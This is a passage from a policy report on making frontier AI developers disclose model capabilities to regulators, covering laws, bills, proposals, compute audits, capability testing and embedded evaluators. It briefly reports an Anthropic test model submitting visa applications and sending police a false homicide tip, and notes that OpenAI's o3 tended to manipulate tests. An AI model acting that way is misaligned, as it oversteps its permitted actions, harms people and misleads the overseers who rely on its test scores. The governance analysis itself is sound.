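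For example, a developer might send its summary on 1 January and connect the model to a new tool in February that doubles its success rate at hacking. The next summary isn't due until 1 April, so a regulator adopting a rule in March would rely on a description the developer knows is out of date, much as the FAA's training officials relied on Boeing's first account of MCAS. California's law mentions written updates "as appropriate", but neither state defines which changes require one.

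The EU requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, which is a better trigger than a fixed date. But the developer decides whether a change is material. Since January, the Commission's new powers have reduced this problem by letting officials ask about a model between reports if they have reason to suspect it has changed.

### Voluntary testing by the US government

The US federal government has relied mainly on cooperation. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, September 2026) found no broad federal requirement for developers to disclose alarming new capabilities or dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Some general laws apply in particular cases. For instance, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider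 it important.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers show models to the government before release. Officials were to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and set the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and developers may ask for a decision while a model is still under development. They may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

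Under the state laws, coverage depends on computing power and revenue. Under the order, officials have to set a threshold by testing what models can do, so the test results directly shape government policy. A developer that wanted a high threshold could withhold its strongest model while officials were choosing the level, and the order gives them no power to demand it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives developers' possible exposure to further scrutiny as another reason not to participate, since those who do may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and safety test results.

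In early August several leading companies agreed to a framework based on the order, but the government decided not to publish it, so the known details come from press reports. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be left out.

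Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, so the government would see them after most of the period of private use had passed. Company staff may also have limited access to a model during the 30-day review. Nolan notes that this would restrict internal use, which earlier proposals often overlooked. But the restriction wouldn't apply to a model that its developer never intends to release or doesn't volunteer.

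Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling the government if the threshold rests on old or incomplete evidence. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and smaller developers feared that the framework would favour their larger competitors.

### The October demand for incident reports

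The government took a firmer position on 9 October 2026, when the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It was responding after Anthropic told officials that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

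*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the task force's full statement, which calls this process "not optional". The statement refers to national security and to a memorandum of understanding with developers, but it cites no law requiring reporting and describes no penalty for failing to report. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to gain more power over these companies. Its legal force is uncertain, though companies that want good relations with the White House have a practical reason to comply.

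The demand covers less severe incidents than SB 53 does. Neither the visa applications nor the false tip appears to have caused injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, so they probably would not count as critical safety incidents in California. But the demand still concerns what a model has done, and a developer that discovers a new capability in testing has no incident to report. Even when a company reports promptly, officials can remain uninformed for a long time, because Anthropic discovered the events only in late September, more than four months after the first application.

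The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It will commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, will build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

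Stan reports, citing Bloomberg and a White House account, that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. But officials are now forming a policy against a deadline, which is when knowing about undisclosed models would help them most. Under the planned system, they would learn about models that had misbehaved, but they would find out that a model had become more capable only if its developer volunteered the information.

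### Bills before Congress

Congress is considering several ways to require disclosure. In September 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced a bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan transparency measure.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes two other proposals that would give the government more direct control. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would then have the kind of leverage that the European Commission had over Facebook and General Electric, but only for models that a developer wanted to release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI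 companies, where they might learn about internal models directly. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

The FRONTIER Act is the most relevant to how officials would write rules. The version of 22 July, in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks after taking public comments and review them at least once a year. The bill's sponsors have revised it since the summer, and Transformer reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

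The July bill improves on the state laws in two ways. A developer's framework would have to cover the decision to use a model internally, even if that use is not "extensive". Any loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. The Under Secretary would also define which changes to a model are substantial, but the bill describes these as changes in how a developer deploys a model, and deployment again means making it available to outsiders. A large improvement in a model kept inside the company might therefore not count as substantial.

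The bill would leave officials short of information when they wrote the first rules. The Under Secretary would have to issue the requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, but developers would have a year to publish their first frameworks. The rulemaking section would not require developers to describe their models in the meantime, so officials would have to rely on public comments and whatever developers chose to tell them.

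At least every two years, the Under Secretary would reconsider the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, but could only raise them. Raising them would make sense if ordinary models came to require more computing power and posed little danger. But if officials discovered that a developer had hidden a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

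## Writing a capability disclosure duty into an AI rulemaking

No law in force in California or the EU requires a developer to report a capability because officials are writing a rule that depends on it. Such a law would have to specify what developers report, when, how and to whom, the details that Judge Rader found missing from JEDEC's patent policy. Since 2024, researchers and campaigners have published proposals that cover some of these details for AI. The link to rulemaking is this report's inference from those proposals and from the patent, merger and aviation cases.

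### Proposals since 2024

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about their current and upcoming training runs, their models' dangerous capabilities and their safeguards. The information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute their own. One aim is to improve regulation, since officials have often been caught off guard. Early drafts of the EU AI Act, for example, did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

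*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) focuses on capabilities that can help both attackers and defenders, such as finding software flaws. It recommends that Congress appoint a coordinator inside the government to collect reports and pass the important ones to agencies that could respond.

Both proposals built on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their training activities and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York have since adopted narrower duties, but neither created a coordinator like the one O'Brien and colleagues described. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill in Congress that would revive part of the 2024 agenda by requiring developers to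 report dangerous capabilities.

Three newer proposals focus on internal models. The America First Policy Institute suggests that the government could extend the voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409 to undisclosed models, require companies to provide access to them, or collect periodic reports on what they can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) would require confidential reports on how far developers have automated their own research. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the same organisation proposed a framework on this subject in October, while the White House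 task force was working on its policy.

| Proposal | What developers report | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Training runs, dangerous capabilities, incidents and safeguards | Before and after deployment | Government; experts and participating developers see part |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dual-use capabilities | Before the public learns of them | A government coordinator, then other agencies |
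| America First Policy Institute | Undisclosed models' test scores and computing power, or access to the models | Monthly, for example; access once a model matches the company's best | National security and other federal agencies |
| Charnock and colleagues | Capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | Regulators and trusted evaluators, with a public summary |
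| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Automation of AI research | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | A federal regulator, which publishes combined findings |

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation ties disclosure most closely to rulemaking, because the regulator would use what it learned from the reports when it next revised its safety standards. But the special reports cover only automated AI research, which the organisation fears could speed up progress in every other area and outpace the schedule for revising standards.

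### What developers would report

Experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues widely agreed that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A vague duty can lead companies to report too much, because they fear liability for leaving something out, or too little, because they fear that a report will fall outside the law's protections. Patent owners responded to disclosure rules in similar ways. A regulator should therefore name the capability areas its rule covers.

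Americans for Responsible Innovation lists five areas that could serve as a starting point: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy (including loss of control). According to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 claiming, among other things, that their companies were close to fully automating AI research. A regulator choosing a threshold based on computing power would want to know about this, because automated research could make the threshold obsolete sooner.

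Within each area, developers would report their test results as numbers, along with the tools, prompts and computing power used to get them. Charnock and colleagues ask for scores on public benchmarks, but their four highest-priority disclosures include only a general account of how internal models differ from public ones. A developer could make that account as vague as Facebook's reply to the European Commission. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the most capable models may be approaching the maximum score on some benchmarks, so a regulator would do better to ask about tasks that its rule is meant to control.

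The duty has to cover models in training and in internal use. Under the America First Policy Institute's proposal, a company would have to disclose any system that matched or beat its best existing model on the government's classified tests, whatever its stage of development. The company could not avoid disclosure by saying it did not intend to release the system. But the planned tests measure only hacking ability, so a company would not have to disclose a model that was worse at hacking and much better at biology until officials had built other tests. The rule could also miss a model that scored 58 when the company's best scored 60, even if the new one needed a tenth of the computing power to train. A regulator setting a computing threshold would need to know about that model.

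A developer cannot report test results for a model it has not trained. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that the developer could instead share the expected dates of training, the computing power and data it plans to use, and how capable it expects the model to be. Officials could check these against each other, and would have reason to ask for an explanation if a developer planned to use ten times as much computing power as before but predicted no improvement.

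Finally, the duty would cover signs of a capability that nobody has tested, such as an engineer seeing a model break into a practice network, or a smaller model doing unexpectedly well on a related task. If the duty covered only tested capabilities, a developer could avoid reporting by not running tests. The developer would describe the sign and say that it had not run a proper test. Limiting this part of the duty to written evidence would encourage staff to stop writing things down, so it should cover what the people in charge of training and testing know.

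### When developers would report

Developers would report when the regulator starts gathering evidence, whenever something material changes, and shortly before the regulator adopts the final rule. The first report would inform the draft, and the last would update any earlier answers that had gone out of date.

Charnock and colleagues explain that fixed reporting dates are easier to enforce, while reports triggered by a change are more informative. Triggers depend on the developer noticing the change and admitting that it matters. In the earlier example, the developer doubled its model's hacking success in February, between quarterly reports. A duty to report material changes within four business days would have informed officials before they adopted the rule in March.

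The word "material" comes from securities law, where it describes facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) takes that standard as a model for AI disclosure. In a rulemaking, a change could be material if it would probably matter to an official deciding the rule's scope, thresholds or tests. Developers would dispute borderline cases, so the regulator should add definite triggers for disclosure, such as a result that crosses a threshold in the draft rule.

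A late report could also delay the rule. US courts require a final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so that people have a fair chance to comment on it. If a new result led an agency to lower a threshold far below anything it had mentioned, the agency might have to ask for comments again. It could reduce this risk by proposing several thresholds at the start and explaining what evidence would lead it to choose each one.

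### How developers would answer

Developers would answer specific questions and a general one about anything else that might affect the rule. For each model and capability area, they would state whether they had a test result, had seen signs of the capability without testing for it, or had neither. They could not leave a space on the form blank to mean that they had found nothing. Officials could then tell whether a model had failed a serious test or had never been given one.

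Americans for Responsible Innovation would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. A similar officer could sign the report, along with whoever runs the tests. The organisation would also protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith, and would never penalise a developer just for making a truthful disclosure. That protection would encourage corrections, but it cannot remove the main reason to conceal capabilities, which is that a truthful answer may lead to a stricter rule.

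Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because regulators can later hold them to a written record. This argument is less convincing during a rulemaking, when a misleading answer about a draft threshold could exempt a company from years of obligations. That is a larger gain than avoiding some awkward questions, which is what a misleading routine report might achieve.

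### Who would receive the reports

Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient should be able to keep information secure, understand it, act on it and remain independent. Few agencies meet all four conditions. The National Security Agency can protect secrets and has technical experts, but it does not write consumer or workplace rules. Kolt and colleagues saw the US AI Safety Institute as an important recipient. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has since changed its name again. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department.

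The best arrangement is probably a small secure office inside the agency writing the rule, with technical help from elsewhere in government. A central coordinator could instead pass reports to several agencies, but the law should then give the officials drafting the rule a right to see them. Otherwise, they could miss what other officials know, as the FAA's training group did.

A recent federal programme suggests that a central system may be hard to run. In the summer of 2026 the government planned Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that officials scaled it back in August to sorting reports and removing duplicates for an existing platform. Critics doubted that the organisation behind the platform could handle the volume of reports that AI would generate, and worried that a single collection of vulnerabilities would attract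 hackers.

### Legal limits in the United States

An agency can demand information only if Congress has given it the power. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal law on rulemaking, requires agencies to invite comments but does not require companies to send any. Some agencies have separate powers, such as the FTC, which can order companies to answer written questions for a study. In January 2024 it questioned five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, about their investments and partnerships. Biden's reporting order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence. The America First Policy Institute writes that the president could require access or reports, but does not identify a law that would authorise this. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators have discussed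 letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A new statute is the safest basis for a disclosure duty, and it could exempt the agency's questions from the White House approval they would normally need.

A company could also object that the reports contain trade secrets. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to reveal these without authorisation, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold them. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that a pesticide maker had given the EPA. The Supreme Court held that if the agency had promised to keep data secret, publishing them could be a taking of the company's property, for which the government would have to pay. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted when the law did not guarantee secrecy. An AI law should therefore state in advance what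 the regulator may publish. Even then, a developer might have a stronger claim than Monsanto, which had submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell a product.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually accept requirements to include plain facts in advertising, but they are more suspicious when the government demands opinions on controversial subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could make a similar argument if a regulator asked whether its model was dangerous, but its case would be weaker if the regulator asked how often the model broke into a test network.

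Confidential reports are also less of a problem than public ones. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit saw little problem with requiring an investment manager to give a regulator information that the public would not see. A duty to give officials factual answers in confidence would therefore probably survive a court challenge, though no court appears to have decided the question for AI capabilities.

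### Secret evidence for a public rule

Keeping disclosures confidential helps with concerns about trade secrets and compelled speech, but it conflicts with the law on rulemaking. Since *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit has held that an agency may not base a rule on data that only the agency has seen, because nobody else can point out mistakes. In 2008 the court faulted the Federal Communications Commission for publishing only parts of the staff studies behind a rule on broadband over power lines. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, doubted that the text of the Administrative Procedure Act supports this requirement, but agencies still have to plan for it.

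Without a public record of the White House's testing framework, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish in October which models the framework covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the framework with bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these revealed the framework only "very partly".

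An agency could instead publish a summary of every reported fact its rule relies on. For example, it could say that at least one developer had a model that broke into more than half of its test networks, and describe the test in general terms. Competitors might guess which developer it was, since there are so few. The summary would still let outsiders argue about whether the evidence justified the threshold.

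An AI regulator could give independent scientists access to confidential disclosures and publish their opinion of the evidence. The FCC gave outsiders similar access when it was writing a rule on business data lines. It required telephone and cable companies to submit confidential data, and let lawyers and experts from outside the companies analyse the data in a secure system if they promised not to reveal them. The AI regulator would also need to limit redactions. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that an adviser on Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposed bill, which would protect developers from some lawsuits in exchange for disclosure, warned that companies might redact too much.

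### The cryptography findings of late 2026

The interests of officials and the public can diverge widely in cryptography, which protects bank transfers and private messages. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. Cryptographers could examine the results at once. A panel of experts quickly found that the results did not break the main US standards, and three days after publication the government's standards agency said it remained confident in those standards.

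Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about other weaknesses they had found but did not publish the details. In The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), British officials distinguish these discoveries from the published papers and say the discoveries concern cryptography now in use. US officials urged organisations to switch to newer methods faster, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Without the details, outsiders could not check the basis for either the advice or the reassurance.

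An agency writing a rule for models that can find weaknesses in cryptographic methods would need to show that a model could find one, how long this took and how much human help it had. The agency could publish much of this without describing the weakness itself. Publishing the weakness before everyone had replaced the vulnerable method would help attackers. Attackers might learn from even a brief summary that a search was worthwhile, so the agency might have to delay some details and ask outside cryptographers with security clearance to check them in the meantime.

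The episode also shows why a developer may hesitate to report. The New York Times reported in December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. The request may have been justified, but a developer that expects a report to interrupt its research has another reason to delay reporting. The law should therefore specify which officials can use a report to restrict research and on what grounds.

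### Objections to the duty

Leaks are probably the most serious danger. A foreign government that obtained reports from every frontier developer would learn which attacks had become possible and which company to steal from. Leaving out model weights and detailed methods would reduce the damage, and officials could examine the most sensitive evidence at the developer's offices. The America First Policy Institute points out that thousands of employees may know about a model before the government does, so a report to a few officials would only slightly increase the number of people who could leak it. But the report would also give attackers a new target, and secure government systems sometimes fail.

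Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer disclosed that it was devoting much more computing power to internal research, its competitors might race to do the same. Confidential reports would reduce this risk. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share information with each other, but this might help them cooperate against the regulator, because each could learn what the others had admitted. During a rulemaking, developers should therefore send their reports only to the regulator, unless a danger is urgent enough that others need a warning.

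Smaller firms could find the cost much harder to bear. Belfield argues that a company planning an expensive training run already has most of the information, and Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the first report. These arguments are persuasive for large developers, but a report costing $200,000 would be 0.2% of a $100 million training budget and 10% of a $2 million one. Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover only companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 operations. A regulator could use a similar spending limit and ask smaller firms only whether they had crossed a named danger threshold.

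If the duty covered every large developer, none could escape it by resigning, as Rambus did, but some might still move their research abroad. The law could cover any developer that sells to customers in the country, but that would not reach a foreign company that used its models only internally. Companies that now talk freely to officials might also start giving only the answers the law requires. A regulator can keep some of those conversations going by continuing to meet developers informally, but it would probably lose others.

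The last objection is that AI moves too fast for a disclosure duty to help. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations when an 18-month rulemaking begins, it would take about 2 × 10^25 at the end by the slowest estimate and about 2 × 10^23 by the fastest. A rule that applied only above 10^26 would then miss new models with the capability that prompted it. Disclosure cannot slow this decline, but reports during the rulemaking would show officials that their threshold was failing while they could still change it. The final rule could also let the regulator adjust the threshold quickly and require developers to report again each time it did.

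### A sample clause

The following text is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill. It would need separate provisions on inspections and penalties.

> 1. This section applies to every developer that spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It applies from the day the agency announces that it is gathering evidence for a rule until it adopts the final rule.
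> 2. Within 30 days of the announcement, the developer must answer the agency's questions about each capability area the announcement names. The answers must cover every model that the developer is training, using internally or offering to others.
> 3. For each model and area, the developer must state its highest test result and the tools, prompts and computing power that produced it; any sign of a capability that it has not tested; and what it has not tested at all. It must also describe any other capability that it has reason to believe would affect the rule.
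> 4. The developer must correct its answers within four business days of learning of a material change. A change is material if a result crosses a threshold the agency has proposed, or if a reasonable official would consider the change important to the rule's scope, thresholds or tests.
> 5. When the agency gives notice that it is about to adopt the final rule, the developer must confirm or correct its answers within ten days.
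> 6. The developer's chief executive and its head of model testing must sign each answer.
> 7. The agency must keep the answers confidential and give them to the officials writing the rule. It must publish a summary of every reported fact on which the rule relies, but may leave out details that would reveal a trade secret or help someone cause serious harm.
> 8. The agency may not penalise a developer merely for disclosing a capability truthfully.

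## Checking whether a developer has told the truth

The sample clause would require a chief executive to sign a declaration, but somebody would still have to check it. Standards bodies do not check whether patents declared essential to a standard are in fact essential. The European Commission learned of General Electric's undeclared turbine from a customer's unsolicited letter, but an AI regulator cannot expect such a letter about a model that has no customers.

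The regulator has to establish whether the developer has a model it did not report, what its models can do, and what the company knew when it signed. Computing records and statements from staff can reveal an unreported model. Independent tests can show what a model does, while internal documents, messages and interviews can show what the company knew. Evidence on one point may not settle the others. For example, a test might prove that a model can break into computer networks without showing that anyone at the company knew it could.

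The declaration also has to contain claims that an outsider can check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. The paper is about the risk that people lose control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure, and a success rate on a named task is much easier to check.

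### Looking for an unreported model

Training a frontier model usually occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks. This leaves traces in cloud bills, electricity use and the logs of the software that assigns work to chips. An inspector can estimate the computing power involved from a simple formula:

*operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds*

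Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. A developer with 50,000 such chips would need about 58 days, or 69 million chip-hours, to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. The inspector could add up the chip-hours the developer used in a year, then subtract those the developer attributes to declared models, customers and experiments. If 70 million were left over, the developer could have trained another frontier model.

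Chip hours that the developer's records do not account for would justify more questions, but they would not prove that a hidden model existed, because failed training runs and badly labelled experiments also use chips. Records that account for every hour would not clear the developer either, because it could have improved an existing model with a small amount of further training or recorded the hidden model's training as something else.

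Running a model also uses computing power. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report what share of the computing power they use to run models internally goes to models doing sensitive work, such as AI research, averaged over a month. A sudden rise could prompt a regulator to ask what staff had started using. To protect business plans, developers could report shares or other summary figures instead of raw amounts.

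Even so, developers may refuse to share such figures. When METR studied Anthropic in 2026, it planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR also got a useful record of when models became available to most Anthropic employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that these dates put models the company never released on the same timeline as the ones it did release. A regulator could ask for the same dates and then interview a few engineers about which models they use. A company would find it hard to hide a popular internal model from such interviews, but could more easily hide one that only a small team had used.

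### How a capability test works

A typical test of whether a model can break into networks has five steps:

1. Testers choose tasks with results they can check, such as retrieving a file from a practice network.
2. They give the model instructions, tools and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes.
3. The model attempts each task several times, because its results vary.
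4. A program or an expert grades the attempts, and testers read the logs to find out why the model succeeded or failed.
5. The testers fix faulty tools, try better prompts and run the test again.

The last step, elicitation, is why a score is usually a lower limit on a model's capability, since a model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt or a larger budget. Chance also matters. A model that fails all 20 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a success rate of only 10% has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and one success may be enough for an attacker.

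A score can also be too high because the model saw the answers in training or found a way to cheat. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's observation that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, tended to manipulate tests. Models can score below their ability too.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, gives an idea of how much elicitation can matter. The institute tested seven models on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. On the corporate network, the best model completed an average of 9.8 steps with the smaller budget. A 59% improvement would bring that to about 15.6.

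In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could improve a model without outside help, using methods such as repeated attempts, better prompts and a little extra training. With eight hours of computing on one advanced chip, they raised the success rate on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to the starting point. Both studies tested hacking on models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the percentages may differ for current models or other capabilities.

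Testers also need time. METR had less time to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini than it had for an earlier OpenAI model, and it expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores. It also said that testing before release was not enough by itself to manage risk.

A regulator should therefore expect its own results to differ from an honest developer's. Suppose a developer declares a 20% success rate and the regulator's testers, with ten times the token budget, get 32%. The British institute found roughly the same improvement, so the gap would not suggest dishonesty. If the testers used the developer's own tools and budget and got 60%, the developer would have much more to explain. The regulator could also run each test at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, officials should assume that the model can do better.

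### Evidence of what the company knew

Emails and plans provided the best evidence against Rambus and Qualcomm. Evaluators have recently found smaller gaps between what an AI developer wrote privately and what it published. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

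Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it was not a lie. But readers could not tell from it how close the company thought it was to the threshold, and METR could tell only because it had the private version. A regulator should ask for the internal analysis behind a declaration, including any estimates of uncertainty.

Checking the original data can also expose mistakes. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer to one question as negative. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support the report's conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence from after the model's release.

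Interviews are better for finding out who had seen a result than for measuring a capability. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and most of its team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two figures can differ because a person who writes code much faster may still wait days for an experiment to finish.

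To make this kind of evidence useful, the law would have to require developers to keep test logs and related messages for some years after a rulemaking. Otherwise, a company could delete them before anyone suspected a false declaration.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with close to an employee's access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious people or competitors. It wanted evaluators to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

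*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. The company compares the arrangement to bank regulation, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks.

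OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI says independent groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, using their own methods.

The right to publish differs greatly between these arrangements, and even between METR's projects at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that let Anthropic block the review entirely, though the company made no redactions.

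| Arrangement | What the evaluators could examine | What the company could remove or block |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews, though Anthropic could decline requests | Anything non-public; METR could disclose that redactions had occurred |
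| METR's employee-like access to Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs; METR may say whether a redaction was justified |
| OpenAI's four assessors, announced November 2026 | Whatever each agreed scope covers | Confidential information; OpenAI may also ask for delays |

METR's study of AI research shows how much these terms matter. METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power and the number of employees, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence,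 so readers had to take much of this on trust. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Redactions from a published report would matter less for a rulemaking if the assessor could show the regulator the full version. None of the published terms described here gives an assessor a clear right to do so. A law could create that right and forbid developers from reducing an assessor's access while officials are writing a rule.

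### Whether embedded assessors are independent

A company that refuses access to an assessor may embarrass itself, but it probably breaks no law, and the public may not always hear of the refusal. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR needed each company's approval for what it disclosed about that company, and the companies had a "silent exit option".

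METR cannot study most undisclosed models without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations that METR carried out with no company involvement, all on Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone could download.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given them. Some METR employees also have close friends at AI companies and share a research centre with AI company staff. Financial auditing rules would probably disqualify people with such ties.

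METR has disclosed much of this itself. It accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. In the study of Anthropic's research, it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR has also published unwelcome findings, including its criticism of the February risk report. But it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. The objection about authority is stronger than the suggestion that METR is too friendly, because even an impartial assessor can see only what the company lets it see.

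### Tests by government institutes

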